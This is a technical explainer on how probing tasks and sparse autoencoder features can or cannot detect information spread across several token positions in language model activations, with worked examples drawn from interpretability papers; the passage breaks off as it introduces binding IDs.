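# Designing Probing Tasks That Test Cross-Token Structure in Language Model Activations

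## Probes, activations and sparse autoencoder features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out what information they hold. For example, to test whether the activations encode the language of a text, researchers can collect them on French and non-French passages and check whether a probe can tell the two apart. Probes also help evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of ideally meaningful parts called features. If one feature is enough to separate French from everything else, it probably represents something close to the concept of French.

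A model computes separate activations for each token, but much of what matters in language spans many tokens. Whether a probing task can detect a feature that spans many tokens depends on details such as which positions the probe can access and how the values from those positions are combined. Papers tend to put these details in their appendices.

### Tokens, layers and causal attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many experiments of this kind, has 26 layers, so a text of 128 tokens gives 128 × 26 = 3,328 activations, each a vector of 2,304 numbers.

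Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position instead of replacing it, and the name for this running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation, the update at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ is:

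$$u_t = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad x_t^{(\ell)} = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}(u_t)$$

The list inside the attention term stops at $t$ because the model learns by predicting the next token, so a position must not have access to what comes after it. Attention with this restriction is called *causal*. Each attention head (one of several parallel units) computes a weight $a_{t,s}$ for every position $s \leq t$. These weights sum to one, and the head adds $\sum_{s \leq t} a_{t,s} W x_s$ to position $t$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier position, the head in effect copies part of that position's activation to position $t$. After a few layers, the activation at a late position can contain information from anywhere in the preceding text.

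*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports copying between token positions in a task where the model has to produce the first letter of a given word. In early and middle layers, deleting the relevant features at the word's position makes the model's answers worse. In later layers the same deletion has no effect, because attention has already copied the letter to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

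### A linear probe, from data to test score

The basic recipe, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets it out, is to train a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's representations. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier available. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a learned weight, adds everything up, and squashes the total into a probability:

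$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) train a probe to tell from an athlete's name whether the athlete plays basketball. "Jimmy Butler" is labelled 1 and "Steve Balboni" is labelled 0. They run Gemma-2-9B on each name and keep a single vector, the layer 20 activation at the last token. Logistic regression on at most 1,024 examples then finds the $w$ and $b$ that best separate the two classes, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising the training set. They try ten penalty strengths and keep the one that does best on a validation set, usually a fifth of the training data. They then score the probe on test examples not used for training or validation. The test sets average 1,945 examples across their datasets.

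Their score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues instead use F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

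A high test score shows that the activation contains information that predicts the label, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of probing as measuring how easy a property is to decode, which is why researchers keep probes small. A large probe may learn the task itself. For example, if an activation held only the two numbers in an addition problem, a large enough probe could learn to add them, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the language model had computed the sum.

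A high score does not show that the model uses the information, because information can stay readable at a position after the model has stopped using it there. In the spelling task, for example, the effect of deletion disappears in later layers. Karvonen and colleagues needed a measure that works at every layer, so instead of deletion they used the direction found by a linear probe for the first letter.

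The score also doesn't show which property the probe has found, because the choice of negative examples determines which explanations the experiment can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for whether a token names a politician. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe may be detecting political content in general, since the negatives include no political terms such as "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, the probe may just be detecting people.

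### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Models seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, and one consequence is that a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, which Karvonen and colleagues write out, an encoder produces a list of strengths $z$, a decoder rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

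$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The ReLU sets every negative value to zero. Column $j$ of $W_D$ is a dictionary direction and $z_j$ is its strength on this input. Together they make up one feature, which many papers call a "latent". The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstructions. The second adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Training also holds the length of the dictionary directions fixed, since otherwise it could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and scaling up $W_D$ to match.

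Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers each. The average number of non-zero features per activation is called $L_0$, and most work uses SAEs with an $L_0$ between 20 and 200. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few strengths.

These equations have no term for position, and the input $x$ is a single activation from one position in a text. The training procedure also removes any remaining trace of order. Karvonen and colleagues fill a buffer with 250,000 activations, draw random batches of 2,048 from it, and refill it when it is half empty. Activations from two neighbouring tokens will usually end up in different batches, and if they share one, the loss treats them like any other pair.

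Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, turn this observation into a formal statement. They read the SAE loss in Bayesian terms, with the reconstruction error as a (negative log) likelihood and the sparsity penalty $\mathcal{R}$ as a prior over features. The penalty is a sum over positions, so the prior is a product over positions. Leaving aside a similar factor for any hard sparsity constraint, it is:

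$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)\big)$$

Every factor has the same form and involves only one position, so the standard SAE assumes that features at different positions are independent and identically distributed. The objective does not reward a feature for staying active through a sentence, and it assumes the same distribution of active features at position 5 as at position 500.

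A standard SAE is trained to encode each position's activation separately, but its features can still reflect text at other positions. Attention carries information from earlier text into the activation at position 500, so an SAE feature there can concern something 300 tokens back. Features at neighbouring positions can also be correlated, because the activations they describe are correlated. Some newer designs do use several positions together. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, trains an SAE on the average activation over a span.

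### k-sparse probing, step by step

An ordinary linear probe could draw on all 65,000 features at once. That would test the dictionary as a whole, but it would not show whether any particular feature corresponds to the concept. A k-sparse probe may use only $k$ features. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method for individual MLP neurons, and other researchers then carried it over to SAEs. With SAE features it goes like this:

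1. **Encode.** Run each text through the model, take the activations at the chosen layer, and pass each one through the SAE encoder. This gives one list of feature strengths per token position.
2. **Reduce to one list per text.** Either pool each feature over the positions, by taking its mean or maximum, or keep the last position and throw the others away.
3. **Rank.** On the training data, compute each feature's average strength over the positive texts and over the negative texts. Sort the features by the absolute difference of the two averages and keep the top $k$.
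4. **Fit.** Train a logistic regression on those $k$ features.
5. **Score.** Apply it to held-out texts.

In symbols, with $\mu_i^{+}$ as the average strength of feature $i$ over the positive training texts and $\mu_i^{-}$ as its average over the negative ones, step 3 gives feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = \lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert$$

The ranking scores each feature on its own to avoid searching the enormous number of possible sets of $k$ features, which Gurnee and colleagues could do exactly only for small $k$. It can therefore miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when one of two features is active without the other. Each feature could then have the same average in both classes, so neither would be selected, even though together they determine the label.

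The pooling method chosen in step 2 affects what the probe can detect. Suppose that on a text of five tokens, one feature has strengths 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and another has strength 2 on every token. Both have a mean of 2, so mean pooling can't distinguish them. Max pooling can, because their maximums are 10 and 2. Using only the last token gives 0 and 2, which misses the first feature entirely. Gurnee and colleagues point to a related weakness of pooling, which is that a feature for French nouns and a feature for French verbs both look like a feature for French after averaging over a passage.

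At $k = 1$ the experiment tests whether a single feature tracks the concept, while at $k = 128$ it comes closer to testing whether the encoding preserved the information. But even a very sparse probe can mislead. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built probing tasks for 1,500 two-word phrases, with negatives in which one of the words appears without the other. Sparse probes on the model's own MLP neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. They then looked up the text on which each selected neuron was most active, and it contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the learned features of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. So a neuron can separate the two classes almost perfectly on the test set without being a detector for the phrase.

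### The two main task sets

Karvonen and colleagues built 35 binary classification tasks for SAEBench from five public datasets. The labels include a person's profession, given a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament document, the programming language of a GitHub file, and the topic of a news story. Each task is to distinguish one class from the rest, and at least a fifth of the examples are positive. They skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, which they call a crude attempt to avoid licence headers.

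The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues are much more varied. Some inputs are only a name, such as an athlete's, or a place in New York, labelled by whether it is in Manhattan. Others are headlines labelled by whether they made the front page, tweets labelled by emotion, or science questions followed by an answer that may be wrong. Other tasks test whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Twenty-one of the tasks concern fixed two-word phrases such as "living room" or "blood pressure", which Gurnee and colleagues had used before.

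| | Karvonen and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Text length | at most 128 tokens | 5 to 1,024 tokens |
| Positions the probe receives | mean over all non-padding tokens | last token only |
| Training examples per task | 4,000 | up to 1,024 |
| Features allowed | $k$ = 1, 2 or 5 | mainly $k$ = 16 or 128 |
| Score | accuracy | AUC |

The row on positions is the one to watch. Karvonen and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum, and kept the mean because it was slightly more accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token because everything relevant has appeared by then, and because most probing studies do the same. (They also ran pooled probes on 60 of their datasets as a side experiment, and the choice of pooling noticeably changed how SAEs fared against ordinary probes.)

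Probing the mean activation over all positions and probing the last token's activation are different tests, even when the label is the same. Seven of the 113 tasks come from SAEBench, including one on whether a piece of code is Python. A probe on the mean can use evidence from every `def` and `elif` in the file, even if the model never combined that evidence itself. A probe on the last token may receive only the activation at a closing bracket, in which case it can succeed only if attention has already moved enough information about the earlier code to that position to identify it as Python.

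## Why a label readable at one token position cannot test for multi-token features

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model has features that span several tokens. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which encodes one token position at a time, and a second method that encodes several positions together. They then compare the two on a probing task, such as predicting the topic of a news story, and both get the same score. If the activation at one position was already enough to predict the topic, the scores could easily have been equal whether or not the second method found anything the first missed.

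A *window* is a run of consecutive token positions that a method handles together. A label is *readable at one position* if a probe predicts it as accurately from one activation as from the whole window. A *contextual feature* concerns earlier text, but the model encodes it in full at one position. For example, one direction might be active at a comma whenever the paragraph so far has been about football. A *multi-token feature* is one whose value can be recovered only by combining activations from two or more positions.

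### The argument, premise by premise

With causal attention, a late activation contains some of the information from earlier tokens and none from later ones. A label can therefore be read from a single position only if that position comes after the evidence for the label.

If a label is readable at one token position, a per-token method can match the score of a good probe on the whole window, because one activation contains everything the probe needs. The method may still score lower if its dictionary leaves out some of that information or spreads the label over more features than a $k$-sparse probe may use. Both are faults in how the method encodes a single activation, and fixing them doesn't require a second position.

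The multi-token method has the same ceiling, so we should expect a tie whether the model has no multi-token features or has thousands that the topic task never requires. Because a tie is equally likely in both cases, it gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

A higher score for the multi-token dictionary wouldn't show that it had captured multi-token features either. Suppose a probe gets 97% from one activation and 97% from the window, while the per-token dictionary scores 92% and the multi-token dictionary 96%. The multi-token dictionary is better on this task, but because the label is readable at one position, the extra four points could come from a better encoding of that position.

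One response is to build other tasks. *Crosscoding Through Time* proposes a feature extractor that works across positions and introduces TempBench, a panel of synthetic and real-world tasks meant to evaluate structure over time.

### Information that is present and information a probe can use

The second premise, that one activation can be enough, has an exact form in information theory. The mutual information $I(Y; X)$ is the number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average. Let $Y$ be the label, $h_t$ the activation at position $t$, and $h_{\text{other}}$ the activations at the other positions in the window. The chain rule splits the total into two parts:

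$$I(Y; \text{window}) = I(Y; h_t) + I(Y; h_{\text{other}} \mid h_t)$$

The last term measures the information about the label that the other positions add to $h_t$. If it is zero, an ideal predictor does as well with $h_t$ alone as with the whole window. If it is positive, the added information need not come from a multi-token feature, because a single position other than $t$ might contain all the information about the label.

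In a transformer, the last term is zero for practically every label, so defining "readable at one position" as "the last term is zero for some $t$" would be too broad. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer activations at the last token. The theorem covers causal transformers with smooth components (such as GELU activations) and randomly initialized weights, and it still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

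So the last activation identifies the whole prompt. Since the prompt determines every other activation in the window, those activations add no information about any label. If the argument against per-token tasks relied on Shannon information, it would rule out every possible task, because no label would require activations from two positions at the final layer.

Different prompts can still produce the same activation if the weights are rounded to a few discrete values (quantization) or if two vocabulary items have identical embeddings. The more important limitation is that an activation can identify a prompt in principle without making the prompt easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct prompts one token at a time, using each recovered token to find the next, but their algorithm needs the activations at all positions of a layer. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation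 alone to future work, and a linear probe cannot do it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits the situation better. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with ordinary resources it carries almost none. They therefore fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and ask how much $X$ helps the best of them:

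$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first line is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves given $X$. The second subtracts this from the lowest loss without $X$, where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only logistic regressions, the result measures the information a linear probe can use. Xu and colleagues call the general quantity $\mathcal{V}$-information.

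Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase $\mathcal{V}$-information. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and so does a neural network layer that turns a nonlinearly encoded property into a linear direction. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) applies the same distinction to linear probes that read one token before and after each part of a layer. In one of the models tested, the embedding step preserves all information about a token's own values, so no later part can add Shannon information about a property that depends only on those values. The paper therefore interprets rises in the probe's accuracy as changes in linearly usable information.

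With this definition, the useful question about a label is how far the window beats the best single position for a given set of probes:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{V}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{window} \to Y) - \max_t I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_t \to Y)$$

The *cross-token gain* is the window probe's test score minus the best test score from a probe at a single position. The best possible window probe can't do worse than the best single-position probe, as long as it can set its weights on the other positions to zero. The measured gain can still be negative when training data is limited, because the window probe has many more weights to fit.

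Whether a label is readable at one position depends on $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions the probe can use, so a claim about readability is incomplete unless it names the type of probe. Some labels that a linear probe can read only from the window may be readable at one position with a small neural network. If researchers allow every function, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, and $\Delta_{\mathcal{V}}$ is zero at the final layer for every label.

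### Two bits at two positions

The smallest example has two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$. Position 1 encodes only $a$ and position 2 encodes only $b$.

Let the first label be "$a$ and $b$", which is true in one case out of four. A fixed phrase such as "living room" has this form, with $a$ for "the first word is *living*" and $b$ for "the second word is *room*". If a probe has only $b$, it can tell that the label is false when $b$ is 0, but when $b$ is 1 the label is true half the time. Its best possible accuracy is 75%, the same as a probe that always answers no, so accuracy makes position 2 look useless.

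Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, gives a different picture. The rule "yes when $b$ is 1" catches every positive and gets two of the three negative cases right:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 83\%$$

The AUC is also 0.83. The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Position 2 provides 0.31 bits, and position 1 provides the remaining 0.50 once $b$ is known. A linear probe that reads both $a$ and $b$ can use all of this information, because checking whether $a + b$ exceeds 1.5 always gives the correct label.

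Let the second label be "exactly one of $a$ and $b$". If the bits mark whether each of two clauses contains a negation, this label is true when exactly one clause does. Knowing $b$ alone doesn't help predict the label, because $a$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same goes for knowing $a$ alone. The two positions together give one bit of information about the label, though each gives none by itself.

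A linear probe on the pair still fails. Ignoring the constant, it gives each case the score $w_a a + w_b b$. The two positive cases score $w_a$ and $w_b$, and the two negative cases score $0$ and $w_a + w_b$. Both pairs of scores have the same midpoint, so one pair always lies inside the other or coincides with it. A positive case therefore outranks a negative one exactly half the time, counting ties as half, and the AUC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. A hand-picked threshold could classify three of the four cases correctly, but logistic regression minimises log loss, and with balanced data its best solution sets both weights to zero and predicts a probability of 50% for every case.

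The remedy is to give the probe the product $ab$ as an extra input, because the label is equal to

$$a + b - 2ab$$

With the product term, the probe is always right. A plain linear probe has zero cross-token gain on this label, even though no single position contains any information about it. A gain of zero can therefore mean either that one position is enough or that the probe can't use the information in the window. The probe's score on the whole window distinguishes the two cases, because it stays near chance in the second.

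The same formula shows how a window can help a linear probe even when the chain rule's last term is zero. Suppose one position encodes only the product $ab$, and a later position encodes both $a$ and $b$ along separate directions. The later position determines the label, so the earlier one adds no Shannon information about it. But a linear probe on the later position has an AUC of 0.5, one on the earlier position has an AUC of 0.75, and one on both positions classifies every example correctly.

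### The same label at a later layer

Now let the model run for another layer. An attention head at position 2 puts its weight on position 1 and copies $a$ across, so that position 2 now encodes both bits. Then an MLP at position 2 computes "exactly one" and writes the result along its own direction. The AUC of a linear probe changes as follows:

| What position 2 encodes | "a and b": position 2 alone | "a and b": both positions | "exactly one": position 2 alone | "exactly one": both positions |
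|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ and $b$, after attention | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$, $b$ and "exactly one", after the MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The text and the labels are the same in every row. At first, a probe needs two positions to read "$a$ and $b$", but after one attention step it needs only one. "Exactly one" goes from unreadable to readable at one position without ever producing a cross-token gain for a linear probe. Position 1 has no access to $b$ at any layer, because $b$ comes later in the text. Whether a label is readable at one position therefore depends on the layer, the position and the type of probe. It is a mistake to sort texts and labels into "local" and "cross-token" tasks once and use that sorting at every layer.

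Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, observed something close to this in a trained network. They generated artificial sentences of 32 tokens from a binary tree. A single hidden symbol at the root turns into two symbols, each of those turns into two more, and so on for five levels, according to fixed rules. Each pair of neighbouring tokens has a hidden parent, each block of four has a hidden grandparent, and each block of eight a great-grandparent. They trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences until it predicted the next token as well as possible. Because they knew all 63 symbols in every tree, they could fit each activation as a sum of contributions from the symbols and see which ones it encoded. (This runs in the opposite direction from a probe, which predicts the symbol from the activation.)

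At the embedding layer, every position encodes only its own token. After layer 1, position 2 encodes the parent of tokens 1 and 2, and position 4 encodes the parent of tokens 3 and 4. After layer 2, position 4 encodes the grandparent of all four tokens.

Suppose the label is that grandparent. At layer 1 its two children are at separate positions, so computing it means combining positions 2 and 4, and the label could be a real test for multi-token features. At layer 2 the grandparent is available at position 4, so a per-token SAE could have a feature for it, and a multi-token method would have no advantage. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found a partial encoding in layer 3 of symbols that they expected only in layer 4, so researchers have to measure which layer makes a label readable rather than infer it from the tree alone. Natural text has no known tree to start from.

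### Long contexts, averages and scattered features

If a probe can read a news story's topic at one token position, the topic label doesn't test for multi-token features, even if the story is hundreds of tokens long. By the end of the story, there may be a contextual feature for sport at every position. A single word such as "goalkeeper" may also indicate the topic through its embedding alone. A probe that succeeds at "goalkeeper" could be using either the contextual feature or the word's embedding. Success at a comma 50 tokens later is better evidence for a contextual feature, but it doesn't require a multi-token feature either.

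So far the danger has been to read too much into a tie. It is just as easy to read too much into a gain. Suppose that five positions each give an independent reading of the same yes-or-no label, and each reading is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right when at least three of the five are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

The window beats the best single position by eight percentage points. With 25 independent readings, the vote is right about 85% of the time. But all five positions carry noisy copies of the same label, and the example combines them only by counting votes. A per-token SAE with one feature for the label would show the same improvement if researchers averaged that feature over the window. Real readings at neighbouring positions are also unlikely to be independent, since the activations share most of their context, and the benefit of voting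 shrinks as the readings' errors become more similar. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time.

Averaging is a serious complication because some sparse probing experiments average by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on the mean of each feature over up to 64 tokens and on the final token. A difference between the two could come entirely from noise that the mean removes. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on chunks of text. It keeps the token stream and the sparse-coding network the same across several chunk lengths to separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of predicting a neighbouring passage.

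Features that activate intermittently can also make a label seem to depend on multi-token structure. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that conceptual features from a per-token SAE commonly activate at scattered positions in a context. Suppose a feature activates independently at each token of a legal text with probability 0.1, and never in other texts. A probe on the last token alone will detect it in 10% of legal texts. A probe on the maximum over 50 tokens will detect it in 99.5% of them, because the chance of missing it at all 50 is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. The gain is large, even though any single position where the feature is active is enough to identify the text as legal.

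In both examples a single fixed position does worse than the window, so the label isn't readable at one position in the sense defined above. A task can't test for multi-token features if its label is readable at one position, but even when the label isn't, the task might reward averaging or searching instead.

Even "$a$ and $b$" in the first row of the table is a weaker test than it looks. A per-token SAE with one feature for $a$ and another for $b$ would pass it if the probe could pool both features over the window and combine them. A dictionary with a multi-token feature for "$a$ and $b$" would do better only if the probe were limited to a single feature. In that case, the multi-token feature scores 1 and either per-token feature scores 0.83.

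### What these tasks can still show

Per-token tasks are still useful for comparing dictionaries. Even if two methods have access to the same information, one dictionary may represent it in a single feature while the other spreads it over fifty, and a probe limited to one feature can detect the difference. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs in this way, all of which encode one position at a time, and found measurable differences without testing for multi-token features. At an $L_0$ between about 40 and 200, the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on sparse probing and several other measures, although it reconstructs activations slightly worse.

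Labels that concern long stretches of text have the same limitation if they can be read at one position. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs favour shallow, token-specific features and miss richer conceptual ones. Probing single positions for a contextual label such as semantic category is a good way to test that claim. If their modified SAE scores higher, it has made contextual information easier to find in a small number of features. But the score can't show whether any of those features needs more than one position.

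A tie on such a task also doesn't answer Lubana and colleagues' objection that SAE training treats positions as independent. Two dictionaries can predict a topic equally well even if one is a much worse description of how activations change over a passage.

### Is a single position the right unit anyway?

One objection to looking for multi-token features is that the model computes from the vectors at individual positions. An MLP takes one activation as its input. The next-token prediction comes from the activation at the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues study that activation for this reason, since earlier positions matter only through their effect on it. On this view, the model can't yet use information that isn't available at a single position, and a feature that spans positions exists only in the researcher's analysis.

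After the last attention layer, positions can no longer exchange information and the next-token prediction depends on one vector, so the objection is right that only the current position is directly accessible there. Before that point, the model can also access earlier positions through attention. Leaving this out would treat the model as one that predicts each token from only the token just before it.

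A vector at an intermediate layer can therefore be ambiguous on its own. The clearest case is the embedding layer, where the word "bank" has the same embedding in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". This causes no problem, because later attention can add the missing context. Other ambiguities can also remain unresolved for several layers, so that similar vectors play different roles in different windows. A dictionary that describes each vector separately would have to give these vectors similar descriptions.

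The ambiguity and the argument about probing tasks both concern usable information, so they are consistent with the proof that different prompts produce different activations. After attention has run, two windows will almost never contain exactly the same vector at their last position, but the difference may be tiny, or in a form that neither a linear probe nor the next layer can easily use.

The reply shows that multi-token features are possible at intermediate layers, not that they are common. The artificial sentences of Cagnetta and Acevedo are one clear case, since the grandparent symbol still depends on two positions at layer 1 and the network combines them one layer later. In natural text, whether a feature spans several tokens may depend on the layer and the label. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 of 26, so about half of the attention layers come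 later and could still combine positions. But a probe that succeeds on a window doesn't show that those layers do this for the label being tested.

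## Four ways information can be spread over several tokens

Information about a label can be spread across token positions in different ways, and a task that detects one of these ways may miss the others. In a French passage, nearly every position may encode the language, possibly along the same direction. By contrast, some models receive the word "patrolling" as the tokens `pat` and `rolling`, neither of which has anything to do with patrols on its own.

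The table below separates four kinds. A *code* is the direction along which an activation represents something.

| Kind | Example | Test that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: the same code at many positions | The passage is in French | A probe trained at one position works unchanged at others |
| Ordered pattern: different codes in succession | `pat` then `rolling` | A window probe gets worse when researchers shuffle the positions |
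| Relation: a link between the contents of two positions | Alice lives in France, Bob in Thailand | The label changes if the countries trade places, but not if the two whole statements do |
| Joint-only information: no position is informative alone | Exactly one of two clauses contains a negation | Probes on single positions stay at chance, while a nonlinear probe on the window succeeds |

The kinds can overlap. For example, if Alice is equally likely to live in either country, you can't tell who lives where from her name alone or the country's name alone, so the relation is also joint-only.

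### Persistence and spurious localization

A persistent label, such as the topic of a news story, can't test for multi-token features, because a probe can read it at a single position once attention has spread the evidence.

If the language is readable everywhere, a sparse autoencoder's feature for French should stay active throughout the passage. But features for broad concepts often activate at scattered positions, which makes them look local. One possible cause is *spurious localization*, an artefact of the sparsity penalty. The penalty applies separately at every position, so a feature that is active for 200 tokens adds 200 times as much to the training loss as one that is active once at the same strength, even though the passage has only one language.

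A small calculation shows how the flicker can arise. Suppose the activation at position $t$ has a component of size $c_t$ along the French direction, and ignore all other features. The SAE picks a strength $z_t \geq 0$ to minimise

$$(c_t - z_t)^2 + \lambda z_t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad z_t = \max\left(0,\; c_t - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Let $\lambda = 2$, and let the component be 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 at five successive tokens. The feature's strengths are then 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. The activation encodes French at all five positions, but the feature is inactive at two of them. The French feature can also flicker in SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest strengths, because it is set to zero wherever $k$ other features are stronger.

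To check for this, researchers can measure the component of the raw activations along the feature's direction at the positions where the feature is silent. If this component is clearly larger than in texts in other languages, the information persists and the gaps come from the SAE. Dictionary directions overlap, so a probe trained to detect French at other positions is a useful second check.

Sometimes the information is local to particular tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* cites a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the activation at a full stop encodes summary information about the preceding sentence that other positions lack. A feature for that summary would also look scattered, but the scatter would accurately reflect where the information is encoded.

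### Ordered patterns and token erasure

At the embedding layer, a word split into several tokens is an ordered pattern, identified only by its tokens and their order. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into `n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`. A probe with separate weights for each position can tell this sequence from the same tokens in another order, but a probe on the average of the four embeddings can't, because averaging discards the order.

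A shuffle control shows the difference if researchers draw a new permutation for each text. If they reuse the same permutation, the probe learns the new arrangement. The control is also weaker at later layers, where attention has already copied information about earlier tokens into later activations. A shuffled activation may therefore still reveal what originally came before it.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes that take a single activation and predict the current token, the next token, or the token one, two or three places back. They trained a separate probe for each offset at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of general text.

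They then tested the probes on prompts about named subjects, keeping the 5,063 that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. At the last token of a subject, such as `Wars` in "Star Wars", accuracy on both the preceding tokens and the current token fell sharply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other tokens. The pattern was the same at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

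The first and middle tokens of the same names showed a much weaker effect, and when a subject was only one token long, probes could still read the previous token at rates near 100%. These results count against the explanation that the probes had seen too few names in training. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model replaces the codes for the separate tokens with a code for the whole word or name.

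They also tried to use the effect to find a model's "implicit vocabulary" in ordinary text. For a candidate sequence of $n$ tokens, they compute the score

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the probes' probability for the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the fall when a probe predicts the sequence's last token from that token's own activation. For the other two, probes at every position in the sequence predict the two tokens before that position. $D_{\text{inside}}$ adds up the falls for tokens that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{outside}}$ adds up the falls for tokens that come before the sequence. A high score means that tokens within the sequence become harder to predict from the activations by layer 9, while tokens before it do not.

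Although erasure is clear on average, this worked poorly as a detector of individual words. On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but they covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, although others were plausible set phrases such as "gold medalists".

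"Erasure" also means only that a linear probe can no longer read the tokens. They remain recoverable in principle, according to the result of Nikolaou and colleagues. A fall in accuracy on the old tokens doesn't by itself show that a code for the new word has replaced them. The supporting evidence for that comes from earlier studies, reviewed by Feucht and colleagues, in which facts about a named subject gather at its last token in early layers.

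If their interpretation is right, a split word becomes readable at its last token early in the model. They chose layer 9 (out of 32) as an endpoint based on the probes' behaviour, which gives a rough idea of how early. A task about split words could then test for multi-token features only in the first few layers.

### Relations and binding IDs

Suppose a text includes the sentence "Alice lives in the capital of France, and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." To output the name of Bob's city, a model has to match each person with the right country. These pairs are made up for the text, so the model's weights can't already contain them, and the model must represent them in its activations.

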